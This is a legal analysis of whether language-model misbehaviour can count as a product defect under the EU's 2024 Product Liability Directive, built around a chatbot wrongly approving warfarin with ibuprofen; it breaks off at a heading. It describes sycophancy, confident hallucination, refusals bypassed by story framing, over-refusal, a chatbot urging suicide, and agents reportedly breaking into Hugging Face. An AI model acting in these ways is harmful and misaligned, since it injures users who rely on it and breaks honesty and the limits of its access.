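# Can a language model's misbehaviour count as a product defect under EU law?

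## What the 2024 Directive requires and which model behaviours are at issue

Product liability law requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their products. In the European Union, it has been based since 1985 on Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive). *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the 2024 Directive, replaces it for products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in reply to users' prompts, and some of that text is false or dangerous. Whether this can make a model "defective" in the legal sense is an open question. As of 5 December 2026, no court has ruled on this question under the 2024 Directive, because the Directive does not yet cover any products.

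### What an injured person has to show

Suppose a man in Munich takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has a sore back. He asks a chatbot whether he can add ibuprofen. The chatbot wrongly replies that the two are safe together, when the combination raises the risk of internal bleeding. Some days later he is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer, and he misses six weeks of work.

For a claimant to get compensation from the company behind a chatbot, there must be a product, a defect in it, damage of a kind the Directive lists, and a causal link between the defect and the damage. Article 10(1) requires the claimant to prove the last three.

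Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Software supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity also counts, so it makes no difference that he never paid for the app. Free and open-source software from outside any commercial activity is exempt. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers are covered, because the legislators also wrote that information is not a product, and some lawyers conclude that the answers are information.

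Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, or less safe than EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. Most of the disagreement about language models is over how to apply Article 7(1).

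The man can sue the manufacturer, which is whoever develops the product or puts their own name on it. A company that sells a health app under its own brand is therefore responsible for it, even if the app uses another company's language model. The model's maker can be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as the makers of ChatGPT and Claude are, he can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. None of them can avoid liability through their terms of use, because Article 15 rules out contractual limits on liability towards the injured person. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

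He does not have to show that anyone was careless. In an ordinary negligence claim, he would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping a test for drug interactions that a competent developer would have run. The company would have a decent defence if its records showed that it had tested thoroughly and the error had slipped through anyway. Under liability without fault, that defence is irrelevant, and a diligent maker of a defective product is as liable as a careless one. The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. In Recital 2 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text of September 2024, they describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

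However, the Directive does not make manufacturers liable for every injury their products cause. Someone who cuts themselves on a sharp knife has no claim, because a knife is supposed to be sharp. Likewise, the man's ulcer does not prove a defect. Article 11 also gives the maker several defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. One current dispute is whether the concept of "defect", when applied to software, indirectly reintroduces the question of how careful the maker was.

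The answer should be the same in every member state. Article 3 forbids member states to keep or introduce rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive's, except where the Directive allows it. Lawyers call this full harmonisation. One judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the final authority on EU law, would therefore settle the test of defect for all 27 countries. National claims on other grounds, such as breach of contract, remain available.

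### Which harms count

Article 6 has a closed list of damage, starting with death and personal injury. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under Recital 21, a medical professional must certify the psychological harm, and it must affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require therapy or treatment. A diagnosed depressive disorder that develops after months of conversation with a companion chatbot could qualify, but a week of humiliation and sleeplessness caused by the same chatbot probably would not.

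The Directive also covers damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes. Damage to a laptop used for both work and games is therefore covered.

The third item, data, is new, and its limit on professional use is different. Destroyed or corrupted files count only if the owner does not use them for professional purposes at all. The European Union's legislators said they set this limit because they feared too many lawsuits. If an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, wipes a freelance translator's disk, the Directive covers her family photographs but not her invoices. If she can restore the photographs from a backup for free, she has no material loss to claim for them either.

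If the damage is on the list, the injured person can also recover the financial losses that result from it. The man in Munich can recover his treatment costs and six weeks of lost pay, and compensation for pain and suffering as far as German law provides it. Small property claims also get easier because the old 500-euro deductible for property damage disappears, as the Austrian communications consultant Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

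Money lost in any other way is pure economic loss, which the Directive does not compensate. If the same chatbot persuades the man's sister to put 30,000 euros into a fund that has already collapsed, she recovers nothing under the Directive, no matter how wrong the answer was or how easily the maker could have prevented it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. It says they are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Its example of lost money is JPMorgan, which leaves an agent's losses with the client.

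Under Recital 24, privacy infringements and discrimination also do not trigger liability by themselves. A chatbot that leaks a user's medical history, or a recruitment tool that marks down applicants with foreign names, may break other laws, and the victims keep their rights under those laws. The Directive does not list damage to reputation as a compensable harm either, so a person whom a model falsely describes as a convicted fraudster would need to show a harm that is covered, such as a certified psychological injury. Companies have no claim of their own, since Article 5 gives the right to compensation to natural persons.

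These limits exclude most of the false or foolish things that language models write, because the result is usually lost time, lost money or embarrassment. The relevant cases involve physical or psychological injury, or damage to belongings or private files.

### Four behaviours

The Directive's articles contain no reference to hallucination or sycophancy, which are researchers' terms for recurring faults in what models write. Each of the four faults below could have put the man in hospital in a different way.

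A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The chatbot might cite a clinical trial of warfarin with ibuprofen that never took place, in the same tone it uses for true statements. Models hallucinate partly because they learn in the first stage of training to continue text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is accurate, and partly because in later stages a confident guess often scores better than admitting ignorance.

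Advice is unsafe if following it exposes the user or someone else to injury, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, if asked about back pain, the chatbot could give the correct adult dose of ibuprofen without asking what other medicines the man takes. Training favours answers that look helpful and complete to the person or program grading them, and the grader seldom has information about what happened to anyone afterwards.

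Developers train models to decline certain dangerous requests, but refusals are inconsistent when a model declines such a request in one conversation and answers an equivalent one in another. For example, when the man asks his question directly, the chatbot sends him to a pharmacist, but when he asks on behalf of a character in a short story, it gives him a dosing schedule. Models learn to refuse from a finite set of examples, which may not cover a new phrasing or another language. Text generation also has a random element, so a model can refuse a question once and answer the identical question later. Making models refuse more often to fix this leads to over-refusal, which means declining safe and legitimate requests.

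Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Here the man writes that he has combined the two drugs before and that his doctor is a worrier, and the chatbot praises him for knowing his own body. Much of this tendency comes from training models on human ratings, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

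One reply can show several of these faults, and a court would not need to choose a label. But each fault makes a different part of the claim harder to prove. Sycophancy probably causes more psychological than physical harm, so recital 21's medical threshold for psychological harm is important. With inconsistent refusals, the conversation that caused the injury may look unremarkable until someone compares it with those in which the model refused.

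### When the rules begin

Article 22 gives member states until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line. Article 21 repeals the 1985 Directive on the same day, but that Directive still applies to products placed on the market earlier. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Article 2 originally applied the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Read literally, this wording left products launched on 9 December itself under neither law. A corrigendum, or official correction, of 7 May 2026 closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

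"Placing on the market" means the first supply in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Every chatbot now in use in Europe therefore falls under the 1985 rules, unless a later update is big enough to make it a new product. Those rules are worse for claimants because they left the meaning of "product" uncertain for new technologies, including AI, as the legislators acknowledged in recital 3 of the 2024 Directive.

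### Where national law stands

Directives do not apply directly in the member states, so each parliament has to write them into national law (Covington, 2025). In August 2026 the law firm Reed Smith sorted all 27 countries by progress. Three had finished: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania on 25 June 2026 and Croatia on 7 July. Twelve had draft legislation and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

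Counts like this are soon out of date. On 24 June, a third law firm's survey, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), listed Lithuania among the countries without significant progress. The Lithuanian parliament passed its law the next day. Some of the countries that had not transposed the Directive in August may have done so by now.

Germany has transposed the 2024 Directive into national law. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, scheduled its vote on the government's bill for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the technology journalist Nicolas (2026) reports that the law passed that month and applies from 9 December, and calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria's government consulted on a draft until 12 November,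 but Januschewsky found on 4 December that no government bill had reached parliament, so Austria has not yet transposed the Directive.

The national texts also differ more than full harmonisation would suggest. The Directive permits some differences, since it leaves compensation for pain and suffering to national law and gives states a choice about the defence for undiscoverable defects. A more doubtful difference concerns the presumption that helps claimants who face "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive", and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the two countries were free to do so.

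If a member state transposes the Directive late, a claimant there may have to rely on general EU law. Suppose the injured man were in Salzburg instead of Munich, and the chatbot was released on 10 December. Unless Austria's eventual statute applies retroactively from that date, general EU law would leave him three routes, none of them good.

He cannot invoke the Directive itself against the company, because under settled case law a directive that a state has failed to transpose creates no obligations for private parties. He can ask the Austrian court to read existing Austrian law in the light of the Directive, which the court must do as far as the wording permits. The wording may not permit much, since the existing statute defines a product as a movable physical thing. Or he can sue the Austrian state. Under the Court of Justice's 1991 *Francovich* judgment, a state that misses a transposition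 deadline owes compensation to people who lose a right that the directive would have given them. But to prove his loss, he would have to show that he would have won against the chatbot's maker, so he would still have to argue that the chatbot was defective, against a defendant that did not build it and has none of the test records.

Suing in Germany would probably not help him. Faegre Drinker warns that uneven national laws may encourage forum shopping, in which claimants pick the country with the most favourable rules. EU rules on which country's law governs a product claim limit this, because they first apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, provided the product was on sale there. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can put pressure on Austria, which may speed up the statute but would not compensate anyone for an injury. In September 2026 the Commission opened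 proceedings over several other overdue directives, and The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that the governments got two months to respond.

### The AI Liability Directive and the fight over reviving it

On 28 September 2022, alongside its revision of product liability, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the file, describes the proposal's two main tools: a rebuttable presumption of causality, which would have made it easier for victims to link their damage to an AI system, and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The people with most to gain were arguably those whom the 2024 Directive leaves out, such as the sister who lost her savings or the applicant with the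 foreign name. Their claims, if they have any, often depend on national fault rules.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation, and says American opposition may have played a part. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Two months later the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted down a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). The 27 national systems of tort law now govern fault-based claims over AI.

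The argument resumed on 22 October 2026, in a plenary debate on global AI governance. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to answer for harm as makers of ordinary goods do: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari disagreed, arguing that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its 2024 law on the safety of AI systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She also accused her opponents of demanding regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese competitors. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said at a Dublin summit the week before that the AI Act is enough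 to deal with autonomous agents.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, replies that the Act provides for fines, which punish the company without compensating the victim (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He is right, but the 2024 Directive does provide compensation for some victims, so the case for another law has to rest on what the Directive does not cover. The comparison with a phone charger is a weak argument for another law, because from 9 December makers of chatbots and chargers are liable under the same rule, at least where the chatbot's answers count as part of the product.

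Van Sparrentak's other demand is for a liability act that also covers testing and development, where the Directive has a gap. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. As background to the debate, Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not have used the Directive in any event, because it is not a natural person.

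The split is not cleanly between left and right. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the AI Liability Directive until the Commission withdrew it, proposed in the same debate international inspections of AI systems, with liability requirements attached. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal by telling members that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", where the national governments sit. He also pointed to the AI Act and the 2024 Directive as laws that already cover some of the same issues. Any new proposal would also need the Council's approval.

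## The view that a model's answers are information or a service, not a product

Before a court considers whether the chatbot in the warfarin case was defective, its maker can argue that the 2024 Directive does not apply. Under this argument, called the exclusion reading, the software may be a product, but a sentence about ibuprofen, not the software, put the man in Munich in hospital, and a sentence is information or at most part of a service. If courts accept this, he can rely only on his contract and on national fault-based law.

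The recitals give the argument some support. In recital 13, the European Union's legislators wrote that software is a product however the supplier delivers it, then added: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". They concluded that liability should not extend to the content of media files or e-books, or to mere source code. In recital 17, they wrote that the Directive should not apply to "services as such". Recitals are not binding, and neither statement appears in the articles. But the articles don't define "software", so judges will probably rely on the recitals to decide what the term covers.

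### The *Krone* judgment

On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* published a column by a member of a religious order with expertise in herbal medicine, on horseradish as a remedy for rheumatic pain. The column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain. She sued the publisher, lost in two courts and appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether a newspaper containing such advice is a defective product.

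In June 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that inaccurate advice printed in a newspaper does not make the newspaper a defective product. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), gives the reasons. Whether a product is defective depends on its inherent characteristics, which relate to matters such as its presentation and use. The advice was a service that the newspaper merely carried, and it was not one of the newspaper's characteristics because it concerned neither its presentation nor its use. The 1985 Directive had no rule on damage from such a service, and the Court took this omission to be deliberate. Liability for services needed separate legislation, which the Commission had proposed in 1990 without success. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

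Mantrov (2023) explains in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* that the newspaper would have been defective if its ink had caused a skin reaction, but that its intellectual content could not make it defective. On Mantrov's account, it does not matter whether the publisher had editorial control over the column.

The Court held that neither the firm that printed the mistake nor the author of the column would be liable under the 1985 Directive. A chatbot's maker can therefore argue that it makes no difference whether the model copied the advice on ibuprofen or composed it. The maker can also argue that the man would have no claim under the Directive if he had read the same sentence in an e-book, and that reading it in a chat window should not change that.

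In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Bertuzzi (2024) predicted that AI companies might use *Krone* in this way. The article also offers the replies that *Krone* concerned a finished product, not a component, and that a model inside another product might count as a "related service", which the Directive does cover.

A bigger weakness is that the Court was interpreting a definition that legislators have since replaced. The 1985 text, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021), covered "all movables" and electricity but did not mention software. Even under that text, Machnikowski's *Product Liability for Information products?* (2022) accepted the result but not all of the Court's arguments.

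The Court's own test may also give a different result for a chatbot. A printing press works the same way whatever the column recommends. The answer about ibuprofen came from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and producing such answers is what the product is for, so it is hard to call the answer unrelated to the product's inherent characteristics. In recital 13, the legislators also described software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and a model generates text by executing.

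### Displayed and generated text

The most detailed reply to the exclusion reading is *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, published in June 2026 by the European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and scholars. It limits *Krone* to information that someone has fed into a system and that the system simply displays, so information that the system generates through its own functioning is not protected. The Institute illustrates the difference with three versions of the horseradish case, each involving a social media platform that developed its own AI system to choose what users see.

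Suppose a user searches a platform for treatments for a skin disease, and it shows a recipe for a horseradish poultice. The person who posted the recipe typed eight hours instead of eight minutes. Because the system displays the post unaltered, the platform gets the same protection as the publisher of a book.

Suppose the system writes the recipe itself from various sources and arrives at eight hours. Its own functioning then caused the injury, and the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system.

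Finally, suppose that people have posted the recipe many times with the correct time, but the system shows only the post with the wrong time because faulty training made it favour the longest treatment. The protection is lost again because the system selected the harmful post, even though it did not write it.

On this view the warfarin case is easy to decide, because the chatbot composed its answer. But the distinction between displaying and generating information comes from the Institute, not the Court, which placed even the human author outside the 1985 Directive. The distinction therefore has to rest on the new definition of a product.

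A model's misbehaviour probably can count as a product defect. Another of the European Law Institute's examples is an app that examines a photograph of the user's skin and wrongly tells her she has nothing to worry about. If everything that software communicates were information rather than a product, the maker of that app would escape liability, and so would the maker of an insulin dose calculator. The legislators can hardly have wanted to include AI systems but exclude software like this. They also named traffic data in a navigation system, in recital 17, as something that can form part of a product, so they did not mean to exclude all information.

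Chatbots that search the web and quote what they find are harder to classify. If a chatbot copies a wrong dose word for word from a hospital's page, it has arguably only displayed the dose, unless it passed over better pages, as the badly trained platform did. A court would then have to examine how well the model chooses its sources to decide whether the Directive applies at all, although courts would normally consider this when deciding whether a product is defective.

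### Tool or service

If the argument about information fails, a company can still argue that it provides a service. Running the chatbot on its own servers doesn't make it a service, because recital 13 expressly covers software-as-a-service, meaning software that customers use over the internet. But EU law has no rule for distinguishing software-as-a-service from a genuine service. The European Law Institute tentatively proposes asking who primarily uses the software. Similarly, a dealer who sells a car supplies a product, while a taxi company uses the same car to provide a service.

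The Institute suggests four criteria for deciding who the user is. The table applies them to a general chatbot, a companion bot and a customer-service bot on a pharmacy chain's website.

| Criterion | General chatbot | Companion bot | Pharmacy's bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses this software over other means? | The user | The user | The pharmacy |
| Who decides when and how often it runs? | The user | The user, unless the bot writes first | The customer |
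| Who enters the prompts? | The user | The user | The customer |
| Who primarily checks the output? | The user | The user | Unclear |

General chatbots and companion bots count as products under this criterion, and the Institute reaches the same result for both. The criterion is who checks the answer, however badly, and nobody at the company reads it before the user does. The result is therefore the same when a user asks about drug interactions and cannot check the answer himself.

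The Institute does not classify customer-service bots, and the criteria give a mixed result for the pharmacy. A customer can ask her question whenever she likes, but the pharmacy chose the bot, as a taxi company chooses the car, and she will probably expect the pharmacy to vouch for the bot's answers. The Institute's closest comparison is a railway company's service desk, where passengers rely on the employee to give them the right train connection.

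If a court calls the pharmacy's bot a service, its developer can still be liable, because the developer supplied the software to the pharmacy as a product. The Institute takes a similar view of a hospital that misses a cancer because of an AI system it uses. It treats the system as a product when considering the developer's liability, but treats interpreting the output as a service when considering the hospital's.

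Other laws may also make the pharmacy responsible for its chatbot. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case in which a chatbot on the website of two doctors' company falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The case was decided under unfair competition law, ended in an injunction and is open to appeal, so it offers little guidance on compensation for injuries.

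### Liability when the chatbot is a service

Even for a genuine service, the European Law Institute sees two ways to bring a claim under the Directive. One relies on *Veedfald* (C-203/99), a 2001 judgment. A hospital run by a Danish local authority had made a defective fluid for preparing donor kidneys, and another of the authority's hospitals had used it. The authority had never sold the fluid, but the Court of Justice held that the authority had put it into circulation and could be liable as its producer.

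The legislators wrote this result into the 2024 Directive by defining "manufacturer" to include anyone who develops a product for their own use. A pharmacy that built its own bot could therefore be liable as the bot's manufacturer, even if answering customers is a service. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) summarises a later case, *Dutrueux*, in which a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. The Court treated the hospital as only a service provider because it had acquired the mattress from a supplier. A pharmacy that bought a finished bot under the vendor's name would be in the same position.

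It is unclear how far *Veedfald* extends. Doctors can test a bottle of fluid separately from the operation, but a customer-service chatbot is almost the whole service. The Institute concedes that the Court might refuse to separate software from a service so closely tied to it.

The other way is to treat the chatbot as a related service, which Article 4(3) defines as a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. A phone app is clearly a product. If its answers come from a remote service that the app's manufacturer controls, that service counts as a component of the app, and a fault in it can make the app defective. Claimants would then not need to settle whether the chatbot itself is software or a service, because a component can be a service. The Institute admits that the Court may find this argument too far-fetched. It would be harder still to apply to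 someone who used the chatbot in a web browser, because there would be no app for the service to be part of.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Suppose the man in Munich asked his question in a health app whose maker had licensed the language model from a large developer. If the model made the app defective, he can claim the full amount from either company. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the app's design or to instructions the app maker gave it. The developer would probably have this defence if the app maker had configured the model never to refer users to a pharmacist.

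The two companies then divide the cost under national law. Article 12 allows small software makers to agree in advance that the company using their component will not seek its money back from them. Bertuzzi expects that large AI developers could ask for the same waiver in their licences. Article 12 would not cover large developers, so the waiver's validity would depend on national law. If the waiver were valid, a small app maker could end up paying for a fault in a much larger company's model.

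A firm may also fine-tune a model by training it further on its own examples. If it sells the result under its own brand, it is a manufacturer anyway. If it keeps the original name, it is still a manufacturer under Article 8 if it substantially modifies the model outside the original manufacturer's control. Where safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or raise the risk. Turning a general model into a therapist could qualify, but training it to write in a company's house style would not. The firm can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. This will be difficult with a language model, because fine-tuning it for one purpose can change how it behaves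 on other tasks.

The original developer's liability depends largely on whether the modification was within its control. Many developers let customers fine-tune models on the developer's own platform, and under Article 4(5) a modification that the developer authorises is within its control. The developer then cannot avoid liability by showing that the modification introduced the defect later. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that this idea of control does not fit the nature of software, whose features depend on how people use it. That criticism is fairer for customers' fine-tuning than for the developer's own updates.

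The exemption for free and open-source software covers only some open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download. In recital 14, the European Union's legislators described such software as free for anyone to run, study, change and redistribute, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses may not qualify. The developer must also release the model outside any commercial activity. A university that uploads a model for other researchers should be exempt. Suppliers are not exempt if they charge for the model or take users' personal data in exchange, unless they use the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

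It is unclear whether the exemption covers a company that gives the weights away and also sells access to the same model on its servers. Uploading software to an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it to the market, but the legislators did not explain how close the link to a paid business has to be for the exemption to be lost. When another company builds an exempt model into a commercial app, that company is liable under recital 15 and the model's developer is not. The man in Munich could still sue the app company, though it might have much less money than the developer.

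### A comparison from Florida

A federal court in Florida has considered whether a chatbot app is a product under American law. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the app was a service, but on 21 May 2025 the court refused to dismiss her product liability claims. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the court treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. The court also let Garcia proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

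This protects companies more than the European Law Institute's approach does. In Florida, a wrong sentence about ibuprofen might count as an expression within the app, so the man would do better to complain about a design choice, such as the lack of a check for other medicines. The Institute would treat the sentence itself as the product in operation. The Florida ruling is also weak evidence of how such a case would end, because at that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no final judgment followed.

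### What only the Court of Justice can settle

National judges will be the first to decide whether *Krone* applies to text that a model composes, where software-as-a-service becomes a genuine service, whether *Veedfald* extends to software, and whether a chatbot can be treated as a related service of its own app. They may well disagree until the Court of Justice rules.

The Court can rule on these questions only if someone is injured and sues, and a national court refers the question while the case is pending. In *Krone*, almost four and a half years passed between the column and the judgment. At that pace, someone injured by a chatbot in early 2027 would get an answer in mid-2031, or not at all if the company settles first. The answer may also be narrow. For example, if the Court held that an app for checking skin photographs is a product, a company could still argue that a general chatbot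 is more like a newspaper.

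## The view that harmful behaviour in use is enough to show a defect

Even if a court accepts that the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen was part of how the product functioned, the man in Munich still has to prove a defect. The behaviour reading helps him most. Under it, he needs to show what the software did in foreseeable use, and that people are entitled to expect software not to do that. He doesn't have to explain why the model went wrong or how the company could have built a better one.

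### The safety the public is entitled to expect

Article 7(1) refers to the safety that "a person" is entitled to expect. In recital 30, the European Union's legislators explained that courts should apply this objectively, by asking what the public at large may expect. It therefore makes no difference to the finding of defect whether the man trusted the chatbot blindly or thought it was usually wrong. (His own carelessness can still reduce his compensation, under Article 13.)

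The standard covers safety, not usefulness, so a chatbot isn't defective just because it writes a dull wedding speech. The European Law Institute connects this limit to the closed list of damage, since manufacturers would soon be liable for pure economic loss if a merely useless product counted as defective.

It also does not matter how careful the maker was, because liability does not depend on fault. In *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, the German law professor Wagner (2024) agrees that the focus is on the product and not on anyone's conduct. But he thinks courts cannot judge a product's design without weighing costs and benefits, so he does not hold that harmful behaviour in use is enough to show a defect.

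### Circumstances that matter for a language model

Article 7(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists nine circumstances that courts must consider, along with any others that are relevant. The Directive does not rank or weight them, so what follows about chatbots is mostly inference.

The first factor in the list is how the product is presented. A company that advertises its chatbot as a health companion raises expectations that a company selling a writing tool does not. Lowering expectations is harder because, under recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A line under the chat window telling users to check important facts would therefore not be enough on its own.

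Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The examples in recital 31 are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. It is similarly foreseeable that people will ask chatbots about medicines, regardless of the terms of use, and leave out relevant facts. Someone with a sore back, for example, may not know that his blood thinner matters. Cases where the user disguises the question as part of a short story are more difficult. A teenager who tries this after a refusal is behaving predictably. It may also be predictable that some users will spend an evening writing prompts to defeat the model's safety training, but a court could well find that misuse unreasonable.

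The needs of the intended users can raise the safety standard. The European Law Institute concludes that a product made for children, the elderly or other vulnerable groups should be safer than one made for the average person. This would apply to a companion app aimed at 14-year-olds. A general chatbot whose terms exclude minors is not intended for them, but if its maker knows that many minors use it anyway, their use is foreseeable and the age limit probably does little to help the maker's defence.

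Under a special rule for products whose very purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. An app sold for checking drug interactions arguably belongs in this group. If it does not warn about combining warfarin and ibuprofen, it has failed to fulfil its purpose. A general chatbot has no single purpose, which makes a claim against its maker harder.

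The company's later conduct is not enough on its own to show a defect. If it withdraws a version of the chatbot after reports of dangerous advice, the court must consider the withdrawal, but under recital 34 the withdrawal alone doesn't create a presumption of defect. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so the man in Munich can't win just by showing that the next version answers his question correctly.

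### Unexpected behaviour from a model that no longer learns

The list also includes the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after release. In recital 32, the EU's legislators based this on a legitimate expectation that software is designed "to prevent hazardous product behaviour". They concluded that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

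It is unclear whether recital 32 covers most language models, which are unpredictable but do not learn in the relevant sense. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, and conversations with users do not change them. The model's answers are still hard to predict, because users can type anything and text generation is partly random.

The wording favours a narrow answer. "Develop" suggests change over time, and the sentence follows directly from one about learning after release. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) ties the new factor to products that continue to learn or gain functions after launch. The European Law Institute also explains the factor by referring to AI systems that adjust how they operate after the user receives them.

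Two arguments support a wider answer. First, a chatbot can acquire features even if its weights stay the same, for example when its maker adds web search or lets it store notes about a user. The second argument extends the legislators' reason. If people may expect a maker to prevent hazardous behaviour in a system that will change in unknown ways, they may surely expect it in a finished model, which the maker can test before anyone uses it. Those tests can include common questions about common drugs, although they cannot cover every prompt.

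The second argument is persuasive, but it makes less practical difference than it might seem to. According to the Institute, the learning factor matters in practice because it removes a defence. Under Article 11(1)(c), a maker can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release, but the maker of a learning system cannot use this defence if the danger arose because the system was designed to learn. The defence is of little use to the maker of a fixed model anyway, because a fixed model that tends to approve taking warfarin with ibuprofen already had that tendency at release.

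Manufacturers might instead argue that they do not control what a model says. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots written when the Directive was still a proposal, mentions a reading that would put a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning beyond the manufacturer's control. That reading is difficult to defend under the final text, because under Article 4(5) a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, whether or not it can predict the chatbot's behaviour. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can clearly supply updates.

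A recital cannot remove the requirement of a defect, so the man still has to show that the answer fell short of the safety the public may expect. This applies even though the sentence in recital 32, read by itself, seems to make the manufacturer liable for any harm that unexpected behaviour causes.

### No need to prove that a safer design existed

The European Law Institute gives the most careful statement of the behaviour reading. It points out that under Article 7(1) a court can look at how the software behaves in operation, and need not examine the code or compare it with a "correct" version. This suits machine learning, where reading the code explains little. The Institute writes that the article "may therefore be interpreted" as making it unnecessary to ask whether the developer could have built the software differently. The court would ask only whether a risk exists and whether people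 can reasonably expect it not to exist.

This view would make a claimant's case much easier to prove. A saved conversation may be enough to show what the chatbot wrote, whereas showing that a safer model was feasible could mean hiring experts to argue about training data and methods that only the company knows.

But the Institute does not adopt this interpretation. It warns that courts must apply it with caution, because defects are the exception in traditional products, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. Causing damage does not by itself make a product defective, since the public is not entitled to absolute safety. The Institute also leaves open whether courts may weigh risks against benefits, and expects the dispute to last until the Court of Justice resolves it.

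National courts will have to set the threshold in each case, and two of the Institute's examples show that this will be harder in some cases than in others. In one, a companion chatbot strongly suggests suicide to a lonely user, who then attempts it and is severely injured. Few judges would hesitate to say that the public may expect a chatbot not to do that. In the other, the app that examines photographs of skin misses a cancer. Doctors miss cancers too, so it is much less obvious that the public may expect an app never to miss one.

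### The pacemaker case

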